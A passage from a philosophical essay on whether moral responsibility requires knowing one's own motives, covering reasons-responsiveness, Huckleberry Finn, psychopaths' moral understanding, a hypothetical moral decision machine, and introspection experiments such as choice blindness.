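The standard may be too low, however. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, discuss an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Fred is so afraid of leaving his house that he has stayed inside for ten years and misses his daughter's wedding. He would have gone out if the house had been on fire, so he is weakly reactive, but it seems harsh to hold him responsible for missing the wedding. Fischer and Ravizza reply that he is responsible, since his fear is not irresistible, but that he may not be blameworthy. This reply is awkward because they also hold that being responsible means being an apt target of attitudes like resentment. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, is open to a stricter test, on which responding only to something as drastic as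 a fire might not be enough.

The answers in the table don't depend on whether Anna knows why she bought the ticket. They would be the same if she thought she bought it for the music but really wanted people to see her there. But the theory requires more than behaviour that varies in the right way. Receptivity is an ability to recognise reasons, including moral ones, so changing a language model's inputs and watching its outputs would test only part of it. Fischer and Ravizza claim that responding to reasons, through a mechanism of one's own, is enough for the *control* that responsibility requires. They keep a separate condition about what the agent must know, such as whether a button starts a treadmill.

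### A blind spot for one person

Todd and Tognazzini think that an agent can have guidance control and still not be responsible. In their example, Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He cannot recognise your pain as a reason not to slap you, though he can recognise anyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them. He sometimes refrains from slapping Jessica, for example, because it would hurt her. His mechanism therefore seems to be regularly receptive and weakly reactive. But if he could not have seen the reason against slapping you, it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring it.

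Fischer and Ravizza could reply that such an odd gap makes the pattern impossible to understand, so Tony is not responsible. But then he would not be responsible for slapping Jessica either, since the same mechanism would produce that act, even though he knows that hurting her is a reason not to slap her.

One repair is to say that receptivity, too, is all of a piece, meaning that anyone who can see one reason can see every reason. Nobody could then have Tony's problem. This is hard to believe, since people do seem to have blind spots. A more modest repair limits the claim to reasons of the same type. If a friend admitted that he should not have broken a promise to Jim but said he could not see what was wrong with breaking one to Jill, we would suspect him of being obstinate. But the problem returns if Tony is blind to everybody's pain and alert to all other types of reason. Todd and Tognazzini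 therefore prefer to add the requirement that there be some possible situation in which the same mechanism operates, the same reason is present, and the agent recognises it. Tony fails this test when he slaps you but passes it when he slaps Jessica.

The example depends on Tony being literally unable to see that your pain matters. If we met a man who cared about everyone's pain except yours, we would normally conclude that he had something against you. Todd and Tognazzini stipulate that Tony has no such motive, but you might still resent being the one person he is willing to hurt for a joke. The more firmly we believe that he is unable to care, the less fitting that resentment seems, and the added requirement then looks reasonable.

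Like Tony, the hiring officer goes wrong only with certain people. Unlike Tony, he can see that the applicant's record is as good as those of people he has invited, and that her name is no reason to turn her down. He does not notice that the name is influencing him. Under the repaired theory, he can therefore be responsible without knowing his motive.

### Huckleberry Finn

Fischer and Ravizza are concerned with when an agent has control, while the philosopher Nomy Arpaly is more concerned with what makes an act worthy of praise. Her best-known example comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a young runaway, travels down the river with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has been taught that slaves are property and that a good boy would report a runaway slave. When he gets the chance to report Jim, he lies to protect him and thinks worse of himself for it.

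Arpaly observes that most of us think Huck did something good and praiseworthy, according to Metapsychology's review of her book *Unprincipled Virtue*. Philosophers call acting against one's own best judgement "akrasia", which usually means doing worse than one thinks one should. Arpaly calls Huck's case inverse akrasia because he does better than he thinks he should.

Whether Huck deserves praise for protecting Jim depends on why he does it. If he had kept quiet because reporting Jim was too much trouble, Jim would have been just as safe, but we would not praise Huck. Arpaly (2003), in *Unprincipled virtue*, holds that an act has moral worth when the agent is responding to the considerations that make it right. Suppose that, after all their time together on the raft, Huck cannot hand Jim over because he has come to see him as a person with hopes and fears like his own. Then Huck is moved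 by what makes it right to help Jim, even though he thinks he is being weak. On Arpaly's view, he does not need to endorse his motive or even be aware of it. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly distinguishes concern for doing the right thing as such from concern for what makes an act right, such as protecting someone's wellbeing or respecting their autonomy. If Huck had acted on the first kind of concern, he would have sent Jim back to slavery, because he believed that was the right thing to do.

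If Arpaly is right, praise depends on which reasons move us, not on whether we know them, and it would be natural to say the same about blame. If Huck deserves credit for a good motive that he mistakes for weakness, it is hard to see why the hiring officer should escape blame for holding an applicant's name against them while thinking he is being fair.

Sliwa (2016) defends a stricter account of moral worth, on which the agent must be motivated by a concern to do what is right and by knowledge that the act is right. Huck believes that helping Jim is wrong, so his act fails this test. The stricter account has the advantage of explaining why Huck's good conduct seems precarious, since he might have turned Jim in if he had tried harder to be good. But Sliwa's account doesn't require the agent to know her own motive. Someone could help a runaway because she knew it was right and later convince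 herself that she had only wanted an adventure. The dispute over Huck is therefore about whether praise requires moral knowledge, and neither answer requires an agent to know what moved her.

Some philosophers say Huck deserves credit because his act reveals his true values, and so who he really is. But it is hard to say whether the real Huck is the boy who cares about Jim or the boy with the guilty conscience. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* recommends dropping talk of real selves from theories that base responsibility on the quality of a person's will. This would not weaken Arpaly's argument, which depends only on the claim that Huck acted out of concern for Jim.

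### Blame for what people fail to notice

Huck and the hiring officer respond to something without realising it, whereas George Sher's cases are about people who fail to notice something that matters. His article "Out of Control" (2006) describes the mother who forgets her dog in a hot car; Julian, a ferry pilot whose mind wanders until his boat is on the rocks; and Ryland, who is too self-absorbed to notice that her anecdote is hurting some of her listeners. Sher thinks we rightly blame these people, though none of them seems to have control over the lapse.

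*Restoring Control* (Levy 2007) explains how Sher tries to reconcile blame with the principle that responsibility requires control. Sher says that an agent has the relevant control if her beliefs, desires and attitudes, including unconscious ones, explain why she did not realise that she was acting wrongly. Ryland's self-absorption explains why she does not notice that her remarks are hurtful, so on this account the remarks are under her control.

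Levy objects that this explains why Ryland lacks control but doesn't restore it. He seems to be right, since a pilot's habit of daydreaming can explain a shipwreck without giving the pilot control over it. Simkulet (2014) argues instead, in *In Control*, that the people in all nine of Sher's cases did have morally relevant control. This is easy to believe of the pilot, who presumably knows that minds wander and can take precautions, but harder of Ryland, who may have had no idea that she needed to pay more attention.

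According to Levy, Sher's account is really a version of the view that people are responsible for whatever expresses who they are. Levy had already criticised Scanlon's and Smith's versions of that view, arguing that Scanlon and Smith confuse bad agents with blameworthy ones. He gives the example of Phineas Gage, a sober and hard-working man who became dissolute after an explosion sent an iron rod through his skull. Scanlon's view implies that Gage became responsible for his new behaviour once the change was clearly permanent. Levy replies that Gage may have been disagreeable but was not to blame, because the injury had damaged his control over his impulses.

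Levy also imagines a neuroscientist who makes a man's character worse by removing tissue, and who may later reverse the change. If only permanent changes count, whether the man is to blame now depends on what she does later, and might even depend on the condition of the fridge where she keeps the tissue.

These examples show that we can think badly of someone without blaming them, but not that blame requires awareness of one's motive. Fischer and Ravizza could agree with Levy about Gage if the injury left Gage too unresponsive to reasons, but the envious manager has had no such injury.

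Levy has a more direct argument for requiring awareness. He imagines two psychologically identical people, Eileen and Eleanor, who both campaign against racism. Both have a slight unconscious preference for white faces, which they know about and work hard to suppress. Levy cites evidence that people cannot suppress the effects of stereotypes on their judgements while another task occupies their attention. One day Eileen is tired or distracted, through no fault of her own, and her bias affects what she does. Eleanor is luckier and keeps hers in check. Levy concludes that Eileen acted wrongly but is not to blame, because only bad luck separates her from Eleanor. He infers that responsibility requires consciousness, though not always at the moment of acting, since people can also be responsible for automatic responses that come from their earlier conscious choices.

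Eileen does seem to deserve little or no blame, but this may be because she did everything anyone could ask of her, which the hiring officer did not. On Levy's view, he is a bad recruiter but not a blameworthy one if he never suspected that names were swaying him and no earlier conscious choice explains his ignorance. This is hard to accept of someone whose job is to compare applicants and who has years of his own decisions to look back on. The argument from luck may also prove too much, since if Eileen's tiredness cancels her blame, Eleanor's luck in being rested should presumably cancel her credit for treating people fairly.

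### Owning the mechanism

Fischer and Ravizza think guidance control requires more than responding to reasons, because a manipulated person can respond to reasons too. In their *Replies*, they discuss Judith, a peaceful woman who has a strong urge to hit a friend because scientists secretly implanted it. She would resist the urge if that were the only way to save the earth from nuclear annihilation. Nothing like that is at stake, so she hits her friend. Fischer and Ravizza say she is not responsible, because the mechanism that produced the act was not her own.

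On their theory, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. Fischer quotes three conditions from the book:

- The agent sees herself as the source of her behaviour, in that her choices and actions have effects in the world.
- She accepts that she is a fair target of the reactive attitudes for how she exercises this agency in certain contexts.
- She bases this view of herself, in an appropriate way, on the evidence.

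This is less demanding than it sounds because, as Williams notes, people most likely take responsibility tacitly as they grow up among others who hold them responsible. A girl who breaks her brother's toy, for example, learns that she can cause damage and that he has reason to be angry with her.

The ownership requirement brings self-understanding back into the theory, but this is an understanding of what kind of agent one is, not of why one did a particular thing. Fischer and Ravizza say an agent need not know everything about a mechanism's inner workings or where its inputs came from. The manager knows that her decisions can cost people their jobs, and accepts that they may resent her if she treats them unfairly. That is enough for her to own her way of making decisions, whereas Bilgrami would also require her to know about her envy.

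Someone who has been manipulated may need to know more. Fischer and Ravizza allow that a person could come to own values that a surgeon had implanted, perhaps by finding out about the surgery and accepting the result. But merely being designed does not have the same effect as being manipulated. According to *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer thinks an agent can be responsible even if someone deliberately determined its conduct through its original design, but not if someone is directly manipulating it when it acts. So having a maker would not, by itself, stop a machine from being responsible.

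The requirement that agents see themselves as fair targets of blame is the most doubtful part of the theory. Mele imagines a philosopher called Phil who becomes convinced that nobody is morally responsible for anything. Phil still makes plans and cares about other people, but he no longer thinks anyone is a fair target of resentment. The theory implies that he is therefore no longer responsible for what he does. Fischer and Ravizza at first accepted this, comparing Phil to a sailor who knows that his rudder is broken. But unlike the sailor, Phil can still control what he does. If he cheated a colleague, she would still resent him even if she knew that he had changed his mind about free will.

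Fischer later said he was willing to drop this requirement. An agent would then only have to see, based on evidence, that its choices and actions make a difference to the world. This is much less than knowing one's motives, and it doesn't require recognizing that other people might have a complaint.

Williams doubts that beliefs about oneself can explain ownership at all. Coming to see oneself as responsible is presumably a kind of reasoning, and on Fischer and Ravizza's theory reasoning is the work of a mechanism. Their explanation of how a mechanism's activity can belong to a person therefore already relies on the activity of a mechanism. Williams suspects that some such circularity is unavoidable, since nobody creates their own agency and everyone has to take it on. For him, taking responsibility includes a willingness to accept fair criticism and learn from it. Phil could do this, whatever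 he believed about free will, by listening to his colleague's complaint, admitting that he had treated her badly and paying her back.

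## Whether a responsible agent must grasp why its reasons matter morally

Phil can answer his colleague's complaint because he sees what was wrong with cheating her. Someone who could not see this might still respond to other reasons against cheating, such as the risk of getting caught. The philosophers Susan Wolf and R. Jay Wallace would say that such a person is not responsible for the cheating. In their view, a responsible agent must be able to grasp moral reasons and govern its conduct by them.

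### Wolf and Wallace

Wolf's *Freedom within Reason* (1990), which Williams summarises, argues that responsibility depends on the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. Wolf rejects two other theories. According to one, people are responsible when they act on values that are truly their own. Wolf objects that a man can hold repellent values deep down because his upbringing left him unable to see anything wrong with them. According to the other, people are responsible only if nothing outside them determines what they do. Wolf argues that this would ultimately require an ability to choose on no basis at all, and she asks what could be valuable about that.

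Her view treats praise and blame differently. A woman who is so honest that she could not steal from a friend still deserves praise, because she has the ability to act rightly. A man who steals because he cannot appreciate any reason against it lacks that ability, so he does not deserve blame.

Wallace reaches a similar condition in *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994) by asking when it is fair to hold people responsible. He answers that it is fair if they have the "rational power to grasp and apply moral reasons" and can control their behaviour accordingly. This is a general power, so an adult who regularly acts well still has it when she cheats a colleague, just as someone who speaks French does not lose that ability when she gets a verb wrong.

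Critics reply that a general power is no help to someone who could not use it when they acted. Wallace answers that we exempt people because something has impaired their powers, not because their actions had causes. Hieronymi questions his starting point, since she does not think blame is a kind of sanction that people could distribute unfairly. Even if she is right, it would be odd to direct a complaint at someone who could never understand what it was about.

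Neither Wolf nor Wallace requires people to know their own motives. The hiring officer can see why a name should not count against an applicant, and the envious manager can see why it would be wrong to dismiss a man for his success. Both have the powers that Wolf and Wallace describe, so requiring those powers would not exempt them from responsibility.

### Hills's six abilities

*Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) gives a more exact account of what it is to grasp why something is right or wrong. Suppose a doctor tells a man with about three months to live that he will recover, because she wants to spare him distress. He believes her and puts off making peace with his brother. The lie was wrong because it took away his chance to decide how to spend the time he had left.

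On Hills's account, someone who understands why the lie was wrong believes that it was wrong and that this is the reason. She also has six abilities, two of which concern cases that are similar but not identical. For a similar case, imagine a surgeon who keeps quiet about the fact that an operation will probably ruin a singer's voice, because she might refuse it. If the doctor understands what was wrong with her lie, she can do the following:

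1. Follow someone else's explanation. When a nurse points out that the patient would have phoned his brother, the doctor sees why that matters.
2. Explain it in her own words. She can say that she decided for him how he would spend his last months, without falling back on a phrase from an ethics course.
3. Get from the reason to the conclusion. If she hears only that a false prognosis would leave a man planning for years he doesn't have, she can work out that giving it would be wrong, or probably wrong.
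4. Get from the reason to the conclusion in the similar case. If she hears what the surgeon is hiding and why, she can work out that he is acting wrongly.
5. Get from the conclusion to the reason. If she hears only that the lie was wrong, she can say that it took a decision away from the patient, and not merely that he might have sued.
6. Get from the conclusion to the reason in the similar case. If she hears that the surgeon acted wrongly, she can say why, even though he never said anything false.

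A doctor who knew only that lying is against the rules would have trouble with the surgeon, who told no lies.

Hills describes what a virtuous person typically has and what gives a right act its moral worth. The full list would be too strict as a test of who can be blamed. A doctor might see clearly that she should not deceive her patient, even if she could not explain why. Huckleberry Finn could hardly have explained why it was right to protect Jim.

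Other philosophers doubt that the list captures moral understanding at all. Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. A doctor who has waited for her own test results may see more quickly what a false prognosis does to someone, without being any better at explaining it. Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, points to people who can explain why an act is wrong but do not grasp how this bears on what to do. A doctor might write an excellent exam answer about truthfulness and fail to connect it with her own patient. Wolf and Wallace require agents to govern themselves by moral reasons, so their accounts need this connection with action more than the ability to explain.

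### What psychopaths understand

Psychopaths seem to provide a real test of this requirement, and Wallace himself exempts them. Blair, in *Understanding the development of the psychopathic individual*, describes psychopathy as a combination of callousness, little capacity for remorse, superficial charm, proneness to boredom and poor control of behaviour. This leaves open what psychopaths understand. A man who robs a pensioner may know that the robbery is wrong and not care. Or he may know that she is frightened but not see her fear as a reason to stop. If he is unable to see it as a reason, he fails the requirement. If he knows the robbery is wrong but doesn't care, he fails it only if he is also unable to act on that knowledge.

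Psychologists borrowed a task from research on children to find out what psychopaths understand. Elliot Turiel and his collaborators found that young children react very differently to a child hitting another child and a child wearing pyjamas to school, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*. One way to show the difference is to ask whether the act would be all right if the teacher allowed it. Levy (2013) reports in *Psychopaths and blame* that children as young as three say talking in class would then be acceptable but hitting would not. Semler suggests that having moral concepts requires at least the ability to tell moral norms from conventional ones.

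In 1995 Blair gave the task to ten psychopaths and ten other patients in secure psychiatric hospitals. The psychopaths did not reliably distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. But they tended to say that neither kind of act would be acceptable, whoever permitted it. If they had thought of morality as mere convention, they should have said that both kinds would be acceptable if permitted. Blair's explanation was that they claimed to take every rule seriously because they wanted to seem reformed.

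Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs*, tried to remove this incentive. They told 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy that half the acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules, and asked them to identify those acts. Total psychopathy scores did not predict the prisoners' accuracy, but IQ and some components of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that the evidence was insufficient to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

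Levy thinks this experiment changed the question. Blair had asked the patients for their own views, whereas the prisoners could succeed by predicting what most people would say. The prisoners also knew that exactly half the acts belonged in each group, which made the task easier. Levy notes that intelligence explained 54% of the variance in the answers, which is what we might expect if prisoners were working out how other people use moral words, as an anthropologist can in a community whose morality she rejects.

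This is a good reason to doubt that the prisoners showed moral understanding, but it does not show that they lacked it. The task is also a poor test of morality, as Levy admits. For example, a boxer can permit his opponent to hit him, even though the rule against hitting people is a moral one.

Later evidence suggests that any general deficit is small. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2018), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with abnormal results on moral decision tasks and at 0.10 with abnormal results on moral reasoning tasks. The larger correlation means that psychopathy accounts for less than 3% of the variation in results, though the average could still hide severe deficits in a few people. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study that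 asked some people whether they found an act acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ both in their personal standards and in their grasp of society's.

### Exempt, partly responsible or simply bad

Levy mentions a psychopath who conned and robbed vulnerable elderly women and said that they "got their money's worth" from his attentions. Wallace would exempt him from moral responsibility if he cannot grasp why their losses matter. The exemption would benefit him little, because it would also exclude him from the moral community, and other people would manage him instead of arguing with him.

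Some people think he would still be partly responsible, because he knows that robbery is illegal. Those who would exempt him reply that he does not see why most rules are worth keeping. Even jumping a queue matters mainly because other people have relied on the rule and will be upset. If he cannot appreciate this either, he deserves only the kind of blame people get for breaking a rule of fashion.

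Others think he is simply a bad man. On views like Arpaly's, which base blame on the attitudes behind an act, he deserves blame because he showed complete disregard for the women, and he could do that without any grasp of morality.

Levy accepts that blame should depend on such attitudes, but argues that the psychopath's are not as bad as they look. An ordinary robber knows that his victim's distress is a moral reason to stop and disregards it, whereas the psychopath has never recognized it as a moral reason. Levy imagines a psychopath in a slave-owning society who fails to help hunt down an escaped slave. He breaks a local rule but isn't ignoring any moral reason. To the psychopath, robbing the women is no different, since it also just breaks a rule that other people care about.

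Levy adds that some psychopaths have trouble imagining their own futures. One prisoner intended to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, but was qualified for none of them. Levy argues that someone like this poorly understands what it is to have plans, and so cannot fully intend the harm of wrecking another person's plans.

The comparison with the slave hunt is not entirely convincing. The man who stays at home harms nobody, whereas the robber uses the women for his own ends, and they resent that more than the breaking of a rule. A successful con man must also have some idea of what his victims hope for. Levy allows that the argument about plans may not apply to psychopaths who successfully pursue long-term goals. But if a man could not see another person's suffering as counting against anything, he would be much like a dangerous animal, and exempting him would make sense. The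 experiments do not show that psychopaths in general are like this.

### Taking someone else's word for it

A junior doctor might tell a dying patient the truth only because a wise colleague says she should. She does the right thing, and will keep doing it as long as she has good advice, but she doesn't understand why it is right. Philosophers call this moral deference. Hills's example is Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but accepts a trustworthy friend's word that it is wrong. Many people find this odd, though they wouldn't mind if Eleanor took her friend's word on whether animals can suffer.

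Hills argues that a friend can pass on a fact more easily than understanding, which takes practice. The junior doctor therefore does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right, and on Hills's view her action lacks moral worth. Julia Markovits disagrees. A doctor's recommendation gives a patient a good reason to take a medicine, and Markovits sees no reason why moral advice should be different. Robert Howell locates the problem in the character of the person who relies on the advice, because a belief taken on trust may not come with the feelings and other beliefs that a good person would have.

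Sometimes deference is clearly the better course. Karen Jones describes Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but struggles to recognise any but the most obvious cases. When women tell him that a man is sexist, he should believe them even if he can't see why. A blog post, *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), argues that the value of understanding gives us a reason not to settle for what others tell us, but no reason to refuse it. The junior doctor should take the advice and then try to understand why it is right, because it would be worse to deceive patients while she worked it out for herself.

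This debate is mostly about how much credit people deserve, which is a separate question from how much blame they deserve. If the junior doctor lies because her wise colleague mistakenly advised her to, the patient can still resent it, because she could have thought about what she was doing to him. Her trust in her colleague may make her less blameworthy, but it does not exempt her. The case would be different if she were capable only of deferring.

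### The moral decision machine

Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, imagines a machine whose designers compile an enormous database of human moral decisions. Each entry, or "snapshot", records the facts of a situation and what a person did in it. When the machine meets a new situation, it gathers the facts, finds a snapshot that matches in all relevant respects, and does what the person did. If the situation changes, it searches again. In a hostage crisis, it would do what a human negotiator once did in a similar one.

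Gudmunsen argues that the machine responds adequately to moral reasons. Those reasons depend on the facts of the situation, and the machine acts on the facts just as the human did. If so, responding to moral reasons does not require emotions, an evolutionary history or a moral code that someone could write down as rules. He considers several objections:

- The machine would be inconsistent. It might copy a cautious negotiator and then, when the hostage-taker refused to surrender, copy one who would storm the building. Gudmunsen replies that this would be erratic but not incompetent.
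- It would copy people's mistakes. He replies that people make mistakes too, and are still responsive enough to count as moral agents.
- It would be using other people's judgement. He compares this to using a calculator, and adds that the database belongs to the machine as much as a brain belongs to a person.
- No two situations are identical. He replies that they need only match in the ways that matter, so a driver on the phone might count as a distracted driver.

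The last reply is the weakest, because somebody has to decide which differences matter. Suppose a patient has asked not to hear his prognosis. His case matches that of the man who wanted to know only if his request makes no moral difference, and seeing that it does make one is a large part of understanding what was wrong with the lie. If the designers settle all such questions in advance, the understanding is theirs, but a machine that can settle them itself is doing more than copying.

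Gudmunsen allows that the machine may be unable to express, identify or understand the reasons it acts on. Yet he later says it has moral understanding because it responds adequately to those reasons. By Hills's standards, it is doubtful that the machine has moral understanding. It could repeat a human's explanation, but it could not reach a conclusion about a case that matched nothing in its database. If the designers replaced the database with a record of cruel people's decisions, the machine would act cruelly just as reliably.

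Gudmunsen also denies that the machine is responsible, but for another reason. He draws on Andreas Mogensen's idea that people who defer on moral questions are not living by values that express who they are. He argues that the machine's actions do not come from its own values, so it is not autonomous and cannot be responsible. He thinks the same may be true of systems that learn from human feedback and perhaps of those that learn from human writing. But children also learn right from wrong by having adults correct them, and we do not say that they are still deferring to their parents once they grow up. It matters more whether a learner can now judge moral questions without help, which the moral decision machine cannot do.

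### How much understanding is enough?

If responsibility required all six of Hills's abilities on every moral question, hardly anyone would be responsible. Hills accepts that most of us lack full moral understanding. Peter can sometimes follow an explanation of why a remark is sexist, but he struggles with new cases. Many adults are sure they should keep a promise to someone who has died but would find it hard to say why. Erich Matthew Jones takes seriously the idea that all justification for moral beliefs ultimately comes from testimony. If so, a rule that excluded everyone whose moral beliefs rest on other people's word would exclude us all. People could still come to understand what they had first taken on trust.

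A very low standard would count too many agents as responsible. Three-year-olds can tell that hitting is a different kind of wrong from talking in class, but few people would hold them fully responsible for hitting. Semler says that moral agents need some sense of what morality covers, but not a complete grasp of it or a correct moral theory. Children acquire this sense gradually. A girl of four may see that she shouldn't hit her brother because it hurts him. A few years later, she may see why it is unkind to invite everyone in the class but one to a party, and as a teenager she may see what was wrong with the doctor's lie. Her parents can reasonably blame her a little for hitting her brother long before they could blame her for a well-meant lie. So the capacity comes in degrees, and a person can have more of it for some kinds of reason than for others.

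Plausibly, a responsible agent must at least be able to understand an explanation of what was wrong with this kind of act, and to act on it next time. Peter meets this standard for many sexist remarks, and so does a doctor who cannot put her reasons into words. The moral decision machine does not, because no explanation would change what it did unless someone altered the database.

Adults who understand less are not always less to blame. A doctor who has spent twenty years brushing off her patients' questions may now understand less than a student would, but that is largely her own doing. A doctor who trained on a ward where everyone lied to the dying has a better excuse. Williams points out that many people behave decently only while they live among decent institutions, so what someone can understand may depend partly on the people around her. If a new nurse on that ward asked the doctor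 why she had lied, the doctor might realize for the first time that the lie needed explaining.

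## How well people know their own reasons

If the dying man's brother asked the doctor why she had lied, she would probably say that she wanted to spare the man distress. That may be true, or she may just have dreaded the conversation. Bilgrami's argument implies that if others can justifiably blame her for the lie, she knows which reason she acted on. The counterexamples so far, such as the envious manager, have been invented. Psychologists have looked for real ones by influencing people's choices and then asking them to explain those choices.

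### People who name the wrong influence

In a survey described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position could have affected their choice, almost everyone denied it.

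In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Such pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers (here, "Tide") from 10% to 20% on average. The students remembered the pairs but hardly ever mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

People also make this kind of mistake about more serious matters. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help a stranger who seems to be having a seizure in another room when more people can hear it. They asked their participants in every way they could think of whether the presence of others had influenced them, and the participants always said no.

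An experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows is closer to the hiring officer's case. Women read a file on someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant had excellent academic results, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, or was someone the reader expected to meet. Each reader judged how intelligent, likeable, sympathetic and flexible the applicant was, and said how the details had affected these judgements. On average, the effects readers reported on their judgements of intelligence correlated at 0.94 with the real effects (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). For the other three judgements, the correlations were between -0.31 and 0.14.

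People who heard only a summary of the details guessed the effects about as accurately as those who had read the file. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the readers were applying common beliefs about what influences people, such as the belief that good results make someone seem intelligent, rather than looking inwards. An accurate account of one's reasons therefore does not show privileged access, which is information about one's own states that an outside observer with the same evidence would lack.

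### People who defend a choice they did not make

These experiments compare groups, so they rarely show that a particular person was wrong. Johansson, Hall and colleagues did so in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 switches at once, and at most 26% including those they mentioned afterwards.

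In most of the other cases, people explained a choice they had not made. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Confabulation is giving a false account of why one acted without realizing that it is false.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried a similar trick with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements, for example that governments should not be allowed to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. A hidden slip of paper then reversed two of the statements but left the ratings in place, so that someone who had opposed surveillance now seemed to support it. When asked to explain their ratings, 69% of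 people missed at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People noticed more often when they had given a stronger rating, but even when their rating was among the most extreme, they missed almost a third of the reversals.

Being able to argue both sides may be a sign of moral understanding, but it means a fluent argument is poor evidence of why someone took the side they did.

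The best-known confabulation comes from a patient whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain to treat epilepsy. In an experiment by the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga, described in *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies*, researchers showed a picture of a chicken claw to the left half of the patient's brain, which controls speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. They asked him to point to related pictures. With his right hand, which the left half controls, he chose a chicken, and with his left hand he chose a shovel. When the experimenter asked why, the half of his brain that controls speech had no access to information about the snow. He could have answered that he didn't know, as *Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex* points out, but he said the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken coop.

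### What these experiments leave open

These findings don't show that people are usually wrong about their reasons, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to make mistakes. They accept that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and that the influence they were testing may not have been the most important one. A student who said he thought of Tide because his mother used it may have been right, even if he would not have thought of it without the word pair. Critics who reanalysed the job applicant data concluded that the readers had some access to what had influenced them.

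*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that psychologists have misread the stocking experiment, because it tests whether people know what caused their decision, not whether they can observe themselves deciding. This argument may defend introspection, but it does not help Bilgrami, whose view requires people to know what moved them.

A better defence for him is that not every cause is a reason. Perhaps the pair on the right looked sheerer because the shopper examined it last, and she chose it because it looked sheerer. In that case she was right about her reason and just didn't know why the stockings looked sheerer to her.

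The switched photographs show that people can invent reasons without noticing. But the experimenter had misled them about which face they chose, and someone who knows why she preferred the blonde woman might still improvise when handed a picture of somebody else. Explanations of real and switched choices were so alike that Johansson and colleagues mention a more radical reading, on which confabulation is the norm. The similarity doesn't establish this, because invented explanations could resemble accurate ones even if most explanations were accurate.

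### Evidence that people often do know

To find out how often people are right about why they made a choice, researchers need an independent measure of what drove it. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), each participant made 100 choices between two rental homes that differed in nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The researchers then estimated from these choices how much weight each feature had.

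Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20, and ignores everything else. One home scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, so its value to her is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.2, or 0.715. Another scores 0.4 for size and 1.0 for its kitchen, which comes to 0.50. She will take the larger home, and after 100 such choices the researchers can estimate her weights quite well. They also allowed for people who used simpler methods, such as looking at only one feature.

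Afterwards, participants said how much each feature had mattered to them. Their answers correlated with the estimated weights at 0.80 on average in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. The average was 0.57 in a study where people chose between real films and had to watch the trailer for one of them. About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. The researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and their average guess was 0.44.

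Participants also reported their weights more accurately than outside observers could work them out. The researchers showed observers all of a participant's choices and paid them for accuracy, but the observers' average correlation was still 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. The participants' reports therefore met Nisbett and Wilson's condition that reports should count as evidence of awareness only if they are more accurate than an observer's. Participants may have relied partly on memories of other choices, but the result suggests that people have some privileged access to their reasons.

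The conditions, however, were favourable for accurate self-reports. The features were laid out in a table, the researchers had told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, and wanting a big kitchen is not embarrassing. By contrast, Morris and colleagues note that people may prefer not to know about their social biases. Even in these favourable conditions, individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance.

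Other studies suggest that people know less about influences they would not think of as good reasons. In *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025) gave 727 people tasks that induce 11 well-known biases. One was the halo effect, in which a good general impression of someone makes their particular qualities seem better. People's reports of these influences correlated with the real effects at between 0.3 and 0.45, so they had only limited awareness of their biases. Higher stakes don't guarantee accuracy either. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, found that parents would have chosen differently about 16% of the time if they had followed the priorities they reported.

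People can also know about an influence and give in to it anyway. In *How does explicit reliability guide choices?*, participants followed sources that were right only half the time and reported fairly accurately that these sources had swayed them. This supports Hieronymi's point that being aware of a motive does not give a person control over it.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

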